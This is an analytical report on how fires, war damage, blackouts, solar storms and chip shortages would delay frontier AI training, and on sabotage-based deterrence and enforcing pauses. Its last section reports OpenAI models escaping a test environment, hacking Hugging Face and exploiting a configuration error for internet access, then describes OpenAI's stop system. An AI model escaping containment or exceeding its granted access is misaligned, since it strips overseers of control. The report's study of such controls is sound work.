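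A data centre fire in South Korea destroyed 96 of the site's 647 systems. Staff shut down the other 551 (85%) to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. A fire in one hall of a training site could likewise force the operator to shut down undamaged halls.

The government took 95 days to restore all the affected systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. By then it had raised its count of those systems to 709. It recovered the last three by moving them to a cloud service at its centre in another city, Daegu.

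Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that only 28 of the 647 systems had a backup server that could take over immediately, and none of those 28 were among the 96 that burned. The agency said it backed up more than 60% of its main systems' data every day. But G-Drive, where about 191,000 officials kept work documents, had no outside copy, and all 858 TB were lost.

The agency said G-Drive's storage was too large and too slow to back up elsewhere. Sending 858 TB to another site is feasible with a good connection, taking about 19 hours at 100 gigabits per second. G-Drive held as much data as about 30 checkpoints of a model with 2 trillion weights, which are about 28 TB each.

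The 95 days are a poor guide to how long a training run would take to recover, because the government had to rebuild hundreds of different systems and a developer would have to rebuild only one. But the developer would need far more computing hardware than a government office system does, and that hardware is harder to find.

### How often data centres burn or lose power

The Energy Incident Register, an independent public list, recorded eight fires and power failures at data centres in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 up to mid-October. By then it held 93 incidents from 26 countries since 2010. Of these, 52 involved fire or overheating, 18 of which the register classed as major. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reported the increase, and ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026) gives the details.

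In 53 of the register's 93 cases, the public reports behind it did not identify the equipment that failed. UPS systems and battery rooms accounted for 22 of the other 40, and backup generators for 15. Equipment meant to keep a data centre running can therefore cause an incident that stops it. A training hall without a UPS, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta, avoids part of this risk, although that site still has batteries or other energy storage to smooth its power demand.

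The apparent trend is weaker than the headline suggests. After DCD's report, the register grew from 93 incidents to 174, but only three of the 81 additions dated from 2024 or later. The original register had therefore missed most of the earlier incidents, and adding them cut the share since 2024 from 51% to 29%. The revised register still shows an increase from 2024 to 2025, but this may partly reflect closer press coverage and the growing number of data centres. The Uptime Institute reported in spring 2026 that data centres had become considerably more reliable over the previous five years, though outages were taking longer to fix and costing more.

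The register also counts a small fire in one room as one incident, the same as the loss of a whole building. It cannot show how likely a large AI site is to be out of action for months.

### The strikes on AWS in the Gulf

In 2026, war put an entire AWS region out of service. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran at the end of February, and a few days later Iranian strikes damaged AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Two facilities in the UAE were hit directly, and one in Bahrain was damaged by a nearby strike, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data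 Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

In April, the war disrupted a second availability zone in Bahrain, and the whole region went offline. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced what it could and could not recover.

| Location | Position in September 2026 | What AWS said would follow |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, one of three zones | AWS cannot restore data and resources held only there | It is replacing damaged infrastructure and will give an update in the coming months |
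| UAE, the other two zones | Recovery work continues | The same |
| Bahrain, the whole region | AWS cannot restore data and resources held only there | It will give an update in early 2027 |

AWS said it had "exhausted every option" to restore what customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Most customers in both countries had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Customers whose only copy was in the Bahrain region or the lost UAE zone lost their data permanently. AWS gave no date for full service in either country and told customers to move elsewhere, as Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports.

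AWS's design protects customers well when zones fail independently. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of being lost in any year, two or more would be lost in the same year only about once in 3,400 years. But a war can damage all three within weeks. In Bahrain, Markovic reports, several zones were damaged, which was more than AWS's redundancy could withstand. A checkpoint stored only in the Bahrain region could have been lost along with the cluster, even if the storage spanned every zone. A durable checkpoint needs to be in another region, preferably one that the same war or disaster would not reach.

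None of these accounts mentions a frontier training run at the damaged sites. AWS does not disclose what its customers run, so one may have been running there, but this is unlikely because all five of the largest AI data centres are in the United States. OpenAI had been expected to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, but Tom's Hardware reports that nobody had signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. The Gulf case is therefore evidence of how long a damaged site stays down, but not of how a frontier developer would respond.

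### Moving a run

To move a run, the developer needs a surviving checkpoint, the training data, enough free accelerators that can run its software, and a new way of dividing the model among them.

The checkpoint is quick to send. The transfer time is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. For a model with 2 trillion weights and a link of 100 gigabits per second, this gives

28 TB × 8 bits per byte / 100 gigabits per second = 2,240 seconds, or about 37 minutes

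The table shows this case along with Reflection's Beam and two other link speeds. It assumes that the transfer can use the whole link.

| Checkpoint | 10 gigabits per second | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, 7.7 TB | 1.7 hours | 10 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 2 trillion weights, 28 TB | 6.2 hours | 37 minutes | 9 minutes |

If the developer already stores its durable checkpoints at the new site, it can skip this step.

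The training data is larger but less urgent. At 4 bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens of text come to 120 TB, which would take 2.7 hours to send at 100 gigabits per second. But a run that uses this text over 90 days reads only about 15 megabytes per second, so it can restart long before all the text has arrived. A collection of images and video could be much larger. Sending 10,000 TB at the same speed would take more than nine days, though the developer could avoid this delay by keeping a second copy elsewhere.

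Finding accelerators is likely to take much longer. If a run has D days left on G accelerators and the developer can find only F free ones of the same speed, the rest of the run takes

D × G / F days

For a run with 60 days left on 100,000 GPUs, the delays would be as follows.

| Free GPUs | Days to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60 | None |
| 75,000 | 80 | 20 days |
| 50,000 | 120 | 60 days |
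| 25,000 | 240 | 180 days |

Having too few GPUs can delay the run by months, while sending the checkpoint takes hours at most.

Developers rarely leave tens of thousands of accelerators idle. In 2025, for example, Anthropic was pausing training runs during the day to free chips for users' requests. Justin Copie, who heads an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. His company benefits when AWS expands, so his statement alone is weak evidence, but it fits with how developers ration their chips.

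A developer that lost a site would therefore have to rent accelerators from others or take them from its own inference and experiments. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100s at one site and 700,000 at others. If it lost the large site while a run was using half of that site's capacity, continuing at full speed would take 500,000 of the remaining 700,000. That would leave 200,000 for other research and all its customers, including any the lost site had served. The length of the delay would depend largely on how much revenue and other research the company was willing to give up.

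The replacement chips also have to be compatible with the developer's training software. Any accelerator can load the weights in a checkpoint once software has converted them to a suitable format, but training software is less portable. Developers tune it for a particular chip, and code written for Nvidia's GPUs will not run efficiently, if at all, on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium2. A developer that already trains on several kinds of chip would have working software for each. Others might spend weeks or months adapting and testing theirs, and would need to check that small differences in rounding did not harm the model.

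Finally, the developer has to fit the model onto the new cluster. Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs used 12 replicas of nearly 8,200 GPUs each. A new site with 60,000 similar GPUs would have room for seven. If each of the seven processed more data per step to keep the total the same, the engineers could keep their settings, but a step would take 12/7 as long, or 34 seconds instead of 20.

If the new chips have a different amount of memory, the developer also has to divide each replica differently. The weights and optimizer state of a model with 2 trillion weights would fill at least 350 H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each, but only about 98 B300s, which have 288 GB. In practice, a replica uses many more chips to run faster and hold intermediate results. The software then has to split the checkpoint into new pieces and send each one to the right machine. Systems such as LiveR already do this when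 a cluster changes size.

No developer has published an account of moving a frontier run after losing a site, so it is uncertain how long this would take. A company with a recent checkpoint at a second site, and a large enough cluster there already running the same software, could plausibly resume within a day or two. It would mainly need to stop other work on the cluster, load the checkpoint and test the new setup. Without such a cluster, the company could wait for accelerators for as long as it takes to build one.

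### Training across several sites

A run that already spans several sites does not have to move when one site is lost, as long as its software can continue without the replicas there. Without that ability, a run across four sites that each have one serious outage a year stops four times a year.

Meta has published the most detail about a cluster in several buildings. Salpekar and colleagues describe the buildings as nearby but do not give distances. Each building connects directly to every other, and Meta can add buildings over time. The links between buildings are slower than those inside each section of a building. If every GPU sent data to another building at full speed, the links could carry only about 36% of it. Delays also grow with distance. They are 7 times as long between racks in the same section as inside a rack, 15 times as long between sections of a building and 30 times as long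 between buildings.

Meta limits the slowdown from splitting a run across buildings by sending only gradients between them, but it does not report how much faster the same job would run in a single building. If its 12 replicas were spread evenly over the four buildings, losing one building would remove three replicas, a quarter of the run's computing power. Meta's tests on small models, which included losing three replicas at once, suggest that training could continue through this without harming the finished model. But a regional blackout or flood could stop all four buildings, because they are close together.

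Google has trained Gemini models synchronously across more than one data centre since the first version in 2023. It has not published the distances between the data centres, the network speeds or the model sizes. Gemini 2.5's TPUs spent a high share of their time computing, which suggests that using several data centres did not make the run unreliable, but this figure does not isolate the effect of distance.

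Microsoft's plan covers the longest distance of the three. It has linked Fairwater Atlanta to a similar site in Wisconsin, about 1,100 km away, through a dedicated fibre network, and intends the two to work on the same training jobs. Light takes about 5.5 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, a tiny fraction of a 20-second training step. Microsoft has not published results from a run across both sites, so the loss in efficiency is unknown.

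The amount of data is a bigger obstacle than the delay. If each gradient value takes 2 bytes, the gradients for a model with 2 trillion weights come to 4 TB. If two sites each add up their own replicas' gradients and then exchange the totals, each site has to send 4 TB, or 32 terabits, at every step. To send that within 20 seconds, the link must carry 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, or the capacity of four 400-gigabit-per-second connections.

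A link of 1.6 terabits per second is fast enough only if the sites can send gradients throughout the step. They can send some gradients while the GPUs are still computing others, but most become available only in the second half of the step. If training had to stop for the whole exchange, each step would take twice as long at that speed, and keeping the pause to 2 seconds would require 16 terabits per second. A large company can build such a link, but it could not quickly rent one to a replacement site after a disaster.

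### Exchanging data less often

Sites can manage with much slower links if they exchange results once every few hundred steps. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Every site starts with the same weights, w, and trains its own copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps. If there are K sites and site i finishes with weights wᵢ, its contribution is the difference

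dᵢ = w − wᵢ

The sites then average their differences and use the result to update the shared weights:

w_new = w − η × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K

If η is 1, the new weights are the average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo improves on this by also carrying over part of the previous updates, which keeps the model moving in directions that the sites' updates have consistently shared. Each site then continues training from the new weights.

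For the two sites with the 2-trillion-weight model, the table compares exchanging data at every step with exchanging it every 500 steps. It assumes that training stops during each exchange.

| Link between sites | Pause per exchange | Time lost, exchanging every step | Time lost, every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 99% | 24% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 5.3 minutes | 94% | 3% |
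| 1.6 terabits per second | 20 seconds | 50% | 0.2% |
| 16 terabits per second | 2 seconds | 9% | 0.02% |

With DiLoCo, communication over a link that would be useless for ordinary synchronous training takes up only a few per cent of the time. Later versions reduce that share further. Streaming DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, using 4 bits per number instead of 16. Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, also lets the other groups continue when one fails.

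In 2024, the AI company Prime Intellect tested the approach over real distances by training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines across three continents. The machines exchanged results every 100 steps. They spent 96% of the time computing when all of them were in the United States and 83% when they were spread around the world.

In addition to the lost time, the merged model may learn less from each step, because the sites' copies drift apart between exchanges. Douillard and colleagues found no such loss with eight groups of machines exchanging every 500 steps, but their largest model had only 400 million weights. In 2025, Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google reported that DiLoCo's results improved relative to ordinary training as models grew, and checked this on models of up to 10 billion weights. Decoupled DiLoCo also came close to ordinary training in small models.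 These results are encouraging, but a model with 2 trillion weights is 200 times the size of the largest one tested.

If the method works at that size, it would make the loss of a site much less serious. With 20-second steps, 500 steps take 2.8 hours, so the run would lose at most that much of one site's work. The other sites would keep their own copies of the model and continue training. A run spread evenly over four sites would lose a quarter of its speed after losing one. If it had 60 days left, it would finish 20 days late, assuming the developer found no replacement machines.

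Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because the machines that generate text do not exchange gradients. They periodically receive new weights and send back the text they generate, which is much smaller. Sending 2 trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes just over five minutes at 100 gigabits per second, while one training step can take minutes to hours. A developer could therefore keep the machines that update the weights at one site and the generators at several others. Losing a generator site would slow the run, but losing the site that updates the weights would stop it until the developer could load a checkpoint elsewhere.

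## Whether physical disruption could slow frontier AI

An outage that delays a training run by a month may set the developer back by less than a month, because the developer can move the run onto chips that were doing other work. The outage may not delay frontier AI at all if a competitor is about to finish a similar model. The delays to the run, the developer and the frontier therefore need separate calculations.

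### The delay to one run

If a run needs D days of training and its cluster is down for a share u of the time, the run takes

D / (1 − u) days

A one-day outage in a 90-day run adds a day, or about 1%. If the cluster loses a week in every 30 days, u is 7/30 and the run takes 90 × 30/23, or about 117 days. The table also includes the loss of the developer's whole cluster. The table leaves out restarts and repeated work, which usually take hours.

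| Disruption to a 90-day run | Total length | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One outage of a day | 91 days | 1 day |
| One outage of a week | 97 days | 7 days |
| A week lost in every 30 days | 117 days | 27 days |
| The whole cluster lost after 30 days, with an equal one free 60 days later | 150 days | 60 days |

There is no published record of a frontier cluster losing a week every month, and even losses at that rate would delay the run by less than a month.

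A developer facing repeated outages could also stop on the planned date, with 77% of the intended computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a frontier run stopped at 77% would have used about as much computation as a frontier run from two months earlier, so finishing 27 days late would usually be the better choice.

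### The delay to one company

Suppose a company loses a share s of its computing and the rest keeps growing by a factor of g each year. It is back at its old level after

t = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln g years

If it loses 20% and its computing quadruples each year, this gives ln 1.25 / ln 4 = 0.16 years, or about two months.

It is realistic to assume that a frontier developer's computing quadruples each year. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its computing quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. More recent figures cover spending on computing, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier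 labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so computing itself would grow roughly 5.2-fold a year at Anthropic and 3.9-fold at OpenAI. Losing 20% of its computing would then set Anthropic back by 1.6 months of growth and OpenAI by two.

The table also includes a growth rate of 2.5, which is how fast worldwide sales of new AI computing are rising each year. A company might grow at about that rate if it could no longer increase its market share.

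| Share of computing lost | Growth of 2.5× a year | 4× | 5.2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 0.9 months | 0.8 months |
| 20% | 2.9 months | 1.9 months | 1.6 months |
| 40% | 6.7 months | 4.4 months | 3.7 months |
| 75% | 18 months | 12 months | 10 months |

At the end of 2025, losing a single site could have deprived Anthropic of 39% of its computing, equal to more than four months of growth at the fourfold annual rate. Amazon's New Carlisle campus then held about 470,000 of Anthropic's roughly 1.19 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The campus has since grown to 818,000, but if Anthropic's total is on course to quadruple in 2026, it had reached about 4.2 million by late November, and the campus made up only 19% of it.

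The formula probably overstates the lasting damage because it assumes that a company with a fifth less computing will also add a fifth less in future. The next year's additions come mostly from chips already on order and buildings already under construction elsewhere, and the loss of one site need not affect those. A company that lost a fifth of its computing but had planned to quadruple it within a year would still have 3.8 times its original amount by the end of that year, which would put it about two weeks behind schedule. The damage would be worse than the formula predicts if the company lost so many customers that it could no longer pay for the chips it had ordered.

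### What a company can give up to keep a run going

A large developer uses most of its chips for something other than its main training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). Most of the R&D money goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent 9.6% of its R&D compute budget in 2024 on the final training of released models. Two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent 12.3% and 22.6%.

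If final runs took a tenth of research computing and research took half of the company's total, final runs used about 5% of its computing over the year. Doing all of that computing in a single three-month run would take 20% of its chips. Such a company could lose half its computing and still train its next model on time, if enough of the remaining chips were in one cluster or in sites with fast links between them. The estimate is rough because it combines ratios from different years and uses spending as a proxy for computing.

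Cancelling experiments delays or weakens the model after next, because experiments show which methods will work at full scale. Cutting service to users may send them to competitors.

Developers can also rent computing from each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so there is more to rent. But renting is expensive, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that supply was tight and that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. There are also few sellers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing at the end of 2025, and most of them develop frontier models themselves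 or have close ties to a developer.

### The delay to the frontier

If a disruption delays the leading AI developer, the frontier slips by the length of that delay or by the developer's lead over its closest rival, whichever is shorter. For example, if the leader loses six months but its closest rival is one month behind, the frontier slips by one month and the rival takes the lead.

Several developers have enough computing to take over. These are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025.

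| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. A disruption would therefore have to hit all the developers near the front to delay the frontier by months. Even then, developers further behind could catch up. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. If every closed developer stopped for longer than that and Z.ai kept its pace, Z.ai would take the lead in that field. But Z.ai might slow down once the leaders stopped, because companies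 behind the frontier can learn from them which methods work.

Better algorithms and data shorten the delay further, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold each year, and Epoch AI considers a factor of ten or more possible. If a company's computing quadruples while its algorithms become two to six times as efficient, the two together grow by a factor of 8 to 24 a year. Losing 20% of its computing would then set it back by

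ln 1.25 / ln 24 to ln 1.25 / ln 8 = 0.07 to 0.11 years

or 26 to 39 days instead of two months. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments and would have fewer chips for them.

### Concentration and replacement times

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres, and the five largest have 28% of their combined IT power. In September 2026 the tracked sites accounted for about 44% of the world's AI computing, so the top five have perhaps an eighth of the world total. Fifteen of the 99 sites are in Texas, seven in Ohio and seven in Virginia.

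Sites will get larger. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, and Meta's Hyperion could reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's total computing has grown faster than the single-site record, so each company's largest site is becoming a smaller share of its total, as the figures for New Carlisle suggest. SpaceXAI is much more exposed to disruption at one site because it has rented out Colossus 1, and most of its own computing is now at Colossus 2.

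Individual runs may remain concentrated for longer. Epoch AI projects that, if current trends hold, the largest run in late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. No site has that many today, so the developer would need to use one of the new giant sites or spread the run across several sites.

A company that loses a site has to replace the chips, the building and the electrical equipment, and the chips may be the quickest to replace. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, about ten weeks of shipments would match all the computing power at Colossus 2. But customers have already ordered these chips, so a company that lost a site would have to outbid them or persuade a supplier to give it priority.

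Limited memory supply makes it harder to raise accelerator output in an emergency. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire memory output for 2026.

Construction takes longer. Epoch AI found that large AI sites take 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of capacity. Large power transformers, which manufacturers build to order, can take as long to arrive as the site takes to build. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks, or nearly two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. A developer whose substation was destroyed would therefore look for a spare transformer, or take one meant for another project, before ordering a new one.

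These times explain why a wrecked site can stay closed for so long, as Amazon's did in the Gulf. A company that opens a large site every few months replaces the lost computing with the next site, so an owner falls behind by the full 1 to 3.6 years only if it has nothing else under construction. The general shortage of grid power makes a long gap between new sites more likely, because it slows every project at once.

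### Events that strike many sites at once

Competition and spare capacity protect the frontier much less when a single event affects most developers.

In August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The US–Canada task force that investigated it found that some parts of the United States had no power for four days and that parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power around midday but had nearly all of it back by the next morning. After the winter storm of February 2021, officials at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, said that the grid had come within minutes of a collapse that could have lasted for months.

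A week without power would delay a 90-day run by about 8%, plus the time to restart the site. Such a blackout would also be unlikely to stop every developer. Of the five largest sites, Abilene is on the Texas grid, which has only limited links to its neighbours. The other four are on the grid that covers the eastern half of the country, but they are spread across Tennessee, Indiana, Ohio and Georgia, and even the 2003 blackout covered only part of that area. If Texas lost power for months, OpenAI would lose Abilene for that time. Abilene is perhaps 16% of OpenAI's computing, if the company's total is on course to quadruple this year, so the blackout would set OpenAI back by about a month and a half of growth.

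In a severe solar storm, an eruption on the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which can drive currents through long power lines. These currents make the voltage harder to control and can overheat transformers. In March 1989, such a storm blacked out Quebec for nine hours.

Experts disagree about how long the effects of a much stronger storm would last. In *Solar Storm Risk to the North American Electric Grid* (2013), the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a repeat of the 1859 Carrington event, the strongest storm on record, could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for 16 days to two years. The duration would depend mainly on how many spare transformers were available. A year earlier, NERC had concluded that the most likely severe outcome was a voltage collapse, which operators could recover from in hours to days, rather than the loss of many transformers.

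NERC's scenario would delay the frontier by days. In the Lloyd's scenario, about 6% to 12% of the US population would lose power. If AI sites were affected in the same proportion, a 12% loss would set developers back by about a month of growth at the fourfold rate. The indirect effect could be larger, because utilities replacing damaged transformers would compete with new data centres for the same equipment. Lloyd's put the highest risk between Washington and New York, and none of the five largest sites is in that area. It estimated that a storm of this size occurs about once in 150 years.

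TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's AI accelerators, mostly in Taiwan. A war, blockade or earthquake that stopped its factories there would leave existing data centres running but end most of their growth. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's contract chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. But accelerator supply might recover sooner, because that estimate covers chips of all kinds, of which AI accelerators are only a fraction, and TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona.

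A rough calculation shows what a freeze in computing would do. Training computation normally grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, so their product grows by a factor of 10 to 30. With no new chips, only the algorithms improve. A year of the freeze would then bring

ln 2 / ln 10 = 30% to ln 6 / ln 30 = 53%

of a normal year's progress, and the frontier would fall six to eight months behind its usual path. Three years would put it 17 to 25 months behind.

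Developers could postpone the effect by using more of their existing chips for training. A run five times as large as in the earlier example would use about a third of the company's chips for nine months. That would provide one more year of normal growth in training computation and cut the total delay to between 11 and 17 months. It would also leave fewer chips for the experiments that improve algorithms, so the delay could be longer.

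Even the lower figure far exceeds the delay from a blackout or solar storm. A long interruption in chip supply is the clearest example of a physical event that would slow frontier AI. It would affect countries unequally, since Chinese developers can use Huawei's accelerators, which China makes itself. However, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

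### Sabotage as deterrence

A rival government, unlike an accident or natural disaster, might deliberately target the leading developer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage already restrains the AI race between states and could restrain it more reliably. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

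Hendrycks and colleagues' argument concerns superintelligence, which Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines as a system that exceeds human abilities in all strategically important domains. A state that built one might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. If the state kept control, it could overpower its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could do this because frontier AI depends on large, visible and fragile facilities. A state that expects this response gains little by racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

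Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff would be unstable if left alone, and they propose several ways to steady it. States would tell each other in advance how serious they consider each step, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They would build large AI data centres away from cities and keep advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states. They would also agree not to fortify their sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but intend it to give states time and a motive to agree on verification.

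Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier development, notes that this kind of deterrence assumes other states can monitor progress and intervene early enough to prevent superintelligence. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no clear red line like the launch of a weapon in nuclear deterrence. David Abecassis adds that the last stage of development could take days or weeks, which is too little time for rivals to respond.

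In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a clear red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large number of AI systems design their successors without human help. They cite projections that this stage would take months to years, and argue that vague threats can also deter, as they do for cyberattacks on power grids. The weak point in this reply is that outsiders would struggle to see when the line is being crossed. Satellites can find a gigawatt data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are serving customers, testing ideas or designing a new model. Denain and Wu's figures add to the difficulty, because they suggest that a final training run may use only a small part of a company's computing. Outsiders would need spies or inspectors inside the company, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections make the more stable forms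 of deterrence possible.

A second difficulty is that a developer could spread its work over many sites so that no single loss would matter much. The largest companies are already doing so for commercial reasons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project takes years and money that its owner would otherwise spend on getting ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. This reply answers the objection about fortification well but the one about dispersal less well, since Google already trains models across several data centres. Their remaining answer is that inspections could still work if AI development became less centralised.

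Critics worry most about escalation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state might act too early on poor intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became resistant to milder interference, only the threat of military attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for superintelligence as the aggressive act and the threat to sabotage it as self-defence. They also argue that the race itself creates the danger, because without agreed limits a state that was falling behind might prefer a preventive war. In their view, clear rules for limited responses would make war less likely.

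Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose no more if rivals sabotaged its project than if it gave the project up, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the policy is useful even against a determined state, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

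The most direct objection, given how training works, is that the model survives the destruction of a cluster. A durable checkpoint can be stored in another country, and the researchers still know how they made the model. The developer therefore loses computing power and time, but little of what it has learned. Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this objection. *Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, arguing that deterrence might hold back the most advanced systems for a while but that it is implausible that it would stop AI progress for good.

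A company whose computing quadruples each year would have to lose three quarters of it to fall a year behind, and a country with several leading companies would have to suffer losses on that scale at most of them. Smaller losses would cause delays of weeks or a few months unless they kept recurring. To cause a longer delay, a state would have to do much more damage or repeat it, and either would raise the risk of war that the proposal is meant to reduce. The threat of disruption makes more sense as a way to bring a rival to negotiations, which may take only months to begin, than as a way to hold back its AI programme for years. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for a delay of "some years", and their best argument for it is that they think powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years.

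## What this means for ordering and enforcing a pause

A government can stop a training run without damaging anything by ordering the developer to halt it. With a minute's notice, the developer can save a checkpoint of the model and lose almost no work. Without notice, it would usually lose less than an hour of progress. But a developer that still has its chips, software and staff can load the checkpoint and be back at full speed in ten minutes to a few hours, so a pause lasts only as long as someone enforces it.

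The developer does lose time. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate, idle servers and networks lose about $14 million in value a day for each gigawatt of computing equipment. Few would sit idle for long, because the developer could use them to serve customers. The developer would probably lose more by falling behind competitors that have not paused.

A pause that covers only training also lets the developer keep acquiring chips. If the pause began just before a 90-day run and the developer's total computing power kept quadrupling each year, the run would have more computing power after the pause, assuming it still got its usual share of the total.

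| Length of pause | Computing when it ends | Length of the run | Delay to the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 times | 80 days | 20 days |
| 6 months | 2 times | 45 days | 137 days |
| 1 year | 4 times | 23 days | 298 days |

A six-month pause would delay this model by about four and a half months if the training software could use the extra chips. A full six-month delay would require the pause to cover chip deliveries too.

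### OpenAI's halts in 2026

The best evidence on how a real pause works comes from OpenAI, which stopped parts of its own training twice in 2026. In July, two of its models escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When that paper was published on 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving its new Astra models had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

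The second halt was broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitors had detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

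OpenAI has since built a central stop system, described in *Control Room*. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and model output also stops if the system itself goes down. The system covers every research job in which a model generates output. In reinforcement learning, that includes the machines that attempt tasks, so the machines that update the weights soon run out of attempts to train on and have to stop too. Pre-training doesn't involve generating text, so the 35-second figure may not apply to it. But a synchronous pre-training job is technically easy to stop, because losing one machine can halt it.

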